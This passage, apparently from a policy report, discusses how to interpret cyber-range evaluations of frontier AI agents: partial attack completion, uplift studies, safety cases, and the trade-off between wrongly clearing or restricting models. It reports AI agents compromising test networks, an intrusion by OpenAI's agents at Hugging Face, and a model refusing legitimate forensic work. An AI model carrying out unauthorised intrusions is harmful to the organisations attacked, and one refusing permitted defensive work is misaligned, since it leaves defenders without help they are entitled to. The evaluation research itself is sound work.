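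In the first example run at Harrow Optics, the agent completed nine of 12 steps and then stalled at the directory server. Suppose an expert would need 20 hours for the whole attack, including three for the directory server. If the model does everything else and the expert spends an hour checking its work, each attack takes four hours of the expert's time. The expert can then attack five companies in the time one used to take, even though the model's score for full completion is zero.

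The significance of an incomplete attack for a threshold depends on why the model stalled. If it stalled at a step that requires rare skill, such as getting past a directory server, it helps only people who already have that skill, though it lets them do much more. If it overlooked a file, a beginner could point it out, and many more people could carry out the attack. Evaluators should therefore report where and why runs stopped as well as how many finished.

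Testers can quickly study the gap by giving the agent the result it could not obtain, such as access to the directory server, and letting it continue. If it then steals the designs, it needed help with only one stage of the attack. This test shows how much help the model needs, but not whether real people could provide it.

To measure how much a model helps attackers, evaluators need a human uplift experiment, which compares how people perform with and without the model. Goemans and colleagues define levels of attacker for this purpose, including a technical non-expert and a cybersecurity apprentice. If non-experts with the model do as well as apprentices without it, the model has raised them by a level.

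These experiments need many participants. Suppose 10% of unaided participants would complete a range, and 30% would do so with the model. An evaluator would need about 62 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 20 hours each, the study would take almost 2,500 hours of participants' time. Volunteers may also be less determined than criminals, or less skilled at using the model. An attacker who builds an agent might get more from the model than someone who asks it questions in a chat window, so the experiment can't replace automated runs.

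### How long a finding lasts

After a test, users may build better scaffolds, tokens may get cheaper, and the developer may add new tools, even if the model's weights stay the same. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) accordingly lists scope, the conditions in which the argument holds, as one of the four parts of a safety case. A developer could state, for example, that its finding covers attempts of up to 100 million tokens by users who cannot fine-tune the model.

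In other industries, engineers keep a safety case up to date until they retire the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. OpenAI's framework similarly requires the company to reconsider an existing model if a major change, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights, means that the earlier report no longer reasonably applies. The company also watches for new elicitation techniques and reassesses its tests when necessary.

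The developer of a closed model can reasonably rely on a finding for a limited period, because it can retest the model and add safeguards later. The developer of a downloadable model has to predict what other people will do with it over the following years. Goemans and colleagues say that a safety case for such a model may therefore need more foresight.

### From completing a range to crossing a threshold

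Success is in one respect easier to interpret than failure, because a model that has the ability to complete an attack may still fail if its scaffold is poor or its budget is small. Unless the model cheated or the range was faulty, a completed run shows that the model can do what the range required, which may be less than the threshold requires.

An agent that succeeds by following a route the range's builders planted may depend on the particular flaw they chose. Evaluators could test this by repairing the flaw and running the agent again. If the agent found another way in, it would have shown a more general ability.

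Starting the agent inside the network limits some conclusions more than others. A criminal group may be able to buy access to a company's network, so an agent that can carry out the rest of the attack is already useful to it. But an agent given that access has not shown that it can carry out an attack "given only a high level desired goal", as the Critical level requires.

If "hardened" refers only to configuration, patches and security controls, a model can defeat a hardened target on a range without defenders. It might then meet the wording of a threshold while posing little danger to companies with good security teams. Developers could resolve this by stating whether a hardened target includes an active defender.

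Reaching a narrow goal does not show what the agent could do next. Control of Zero Energy's research systems is weak evidence that an agent could damage a factory or disrupt a bank, so a range's objective should match the threat model behind the threshold.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes also all came from one network, Zero Energy, which limits what they show about other networks. Even if AISI had picked Zero Energy at random from all hardened networks, beating it would show, at 95% confidence, only that the model can beat at least 5% of them. Beating 12 out of 12 randomly picked networks would raise that figure to 78%.

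AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) rightly concludes only that the models could compromise "a more secure network" without human help. The result is strong evidence that they meet one part of OpenAI's attack condition at the Critical level, but it doesn't show whether their strategy was novel.

### Rules for deciding under uncertainty

Neither failing nor completing an end-to-end attack shows conclusively whether a model has crossed a threshold, so developers need rules for acting on incomplete evidence. The simplest is to leave a safety margin. Goemans and colleagues recommend setting thresholds conservatively, so that a model below the threshold would not become dangerous after a modest improvement. But it is hard to know how large the margin should be. When AISI raised its token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, the measured time horizon of its strongest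 model increased sevenfold, so a twofold margin would have been far too small.

Developers can also set early-warning levels, such as Google DeepMind's alert threshold. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" on its automated tests in advance. If a model passes one, the company's safety advisers can ask for more evidence from experts or outside evaluators. If it doesn't, they may decide that no further action is needed, so the warning is useful only if the test detects progress early enough.

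Full completion of a hard range is a poor early-warning measure. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so an alert based on completions would have given no warning before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two months later. Measuring progress through the milestones, or success on a slightly easier version of the network, might have given some.

Precautionary classification, which OpenAI used for GPT-5.3-Codex, is the better default when the possible harm is severe and the tests are weak. But it needs a stated standard for clearing a model, because ten failures cannot rule out a 26% success rate, and no practical number can rule out every rate above zero. Without a standard, the developer could restrict every new model, or declare a model safe whenever the evidence seemed good enough. It could instead commit to a rule, such as clearing a model only after 29 failures in 29 attempts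 on each of several suitable ranges, with a separate test of human uplift.

OpenAI's framework makes waiting for such evidence less risky, because the company starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before formally deciding whether it has. The safeguards are then more likely to be ready if the company decides that the model has crossed it.

Retesting after release can correct an initial mistake. Goemans and colleagues consider monitoring especially important for novel attacks, which evaluators cannot list in advance. They would require a developer to have procedures for revising its safety case and for taking the model offline quickly. They also warn that damage may occur faster than the developer can respond, and that a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. Developers should therefore make the first decision cautiously even if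 they plan to retest.

Ranges graded by difficulty would improve all of these rules. An evaluator could build several versions of Harrow Optics, first with its original weaknesses, then fully patched, then with separate administrator accounts, and finally with a security team on duty. The version where an agent first failed would show which protections still worked against it. It would also show how close the agent was to a threshold, if the developer had said which version the threshold referred to.

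Challenges are difficult to grade because designers can misjudge what an agent will find hard. Irregular sorts its FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty, yet GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of the hard ones than of the medium ones. Designers should check the difficulty ranking with both people and several models. Results would also be easier to interpret if designers changed one protection at a time on the same network instead of comparing unrelated targets.

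### The costs of clearing or restricting the wrong model

If a developer wrongly clears a model, attackers can use it without the safeguards its abilities require. The mistake is permanent if the model is downloadable. It also affects people who had no say in the decision, such as customers of a company whose systems go down.

Wrongly restricting a model slows defenders, because much of their work resembles an attack. They ask models to explain exploits, take malicious software apart, and show that a flaw is serious enough to fix. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) reports that when Hugging Face investigated the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, its main cloud model refused to help with the forensic work. Having to switch to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, delayed the company's response. Bianco argues that most organisations could not have switched so quickly.

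Bianco, who writes for Cisco's security research group, doesn't say how long the delay was. His claim that attackers avoid this penalty entirely is too strong, because an attacker who avoids restrictions by using a downloadable model usually gets a weaker one, as Kimi K3's results on The Last Ones showed. But the gap is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and later estimated 4 to 7 months. A restriction on a closed model may therefore give defenders only a few months before attackers have a similar model.

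A developer can compare these costs with a calculation. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *L* the harm that restrictions would prevent if it is, and *R* what the restrictions cost defenders and other legitimate users. Restricting the model is worthwhile if *p* × *L* is greater than *R*. If *L* is $10 billion and *R* is $500 million, the developer should restrict the model when *p* is above 5%. If attackers could do half of that harm with a downloadable model, *L* would fall to $5 billion and the break-even point would rise to 10%.

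Nobody knows these values precisely, but the calculation shows why the form of the restriction matters. If verified defenders could keep enough access to reduce *R* to $100 million, with *L* still at $10 billion, the break-even point would fall to 1%. Restricting access would then make sense even for a model that is probably safe. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme takes this approach of preserving access for verified defenders.

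Such access has to be in place before an emergency. A company that applies for verification after finding an intruder in its network may wait for approval while the attack continues. Bianco recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse legitimate work and have another model ready. Developers could use the same records to see which refusals hinder defenders most.
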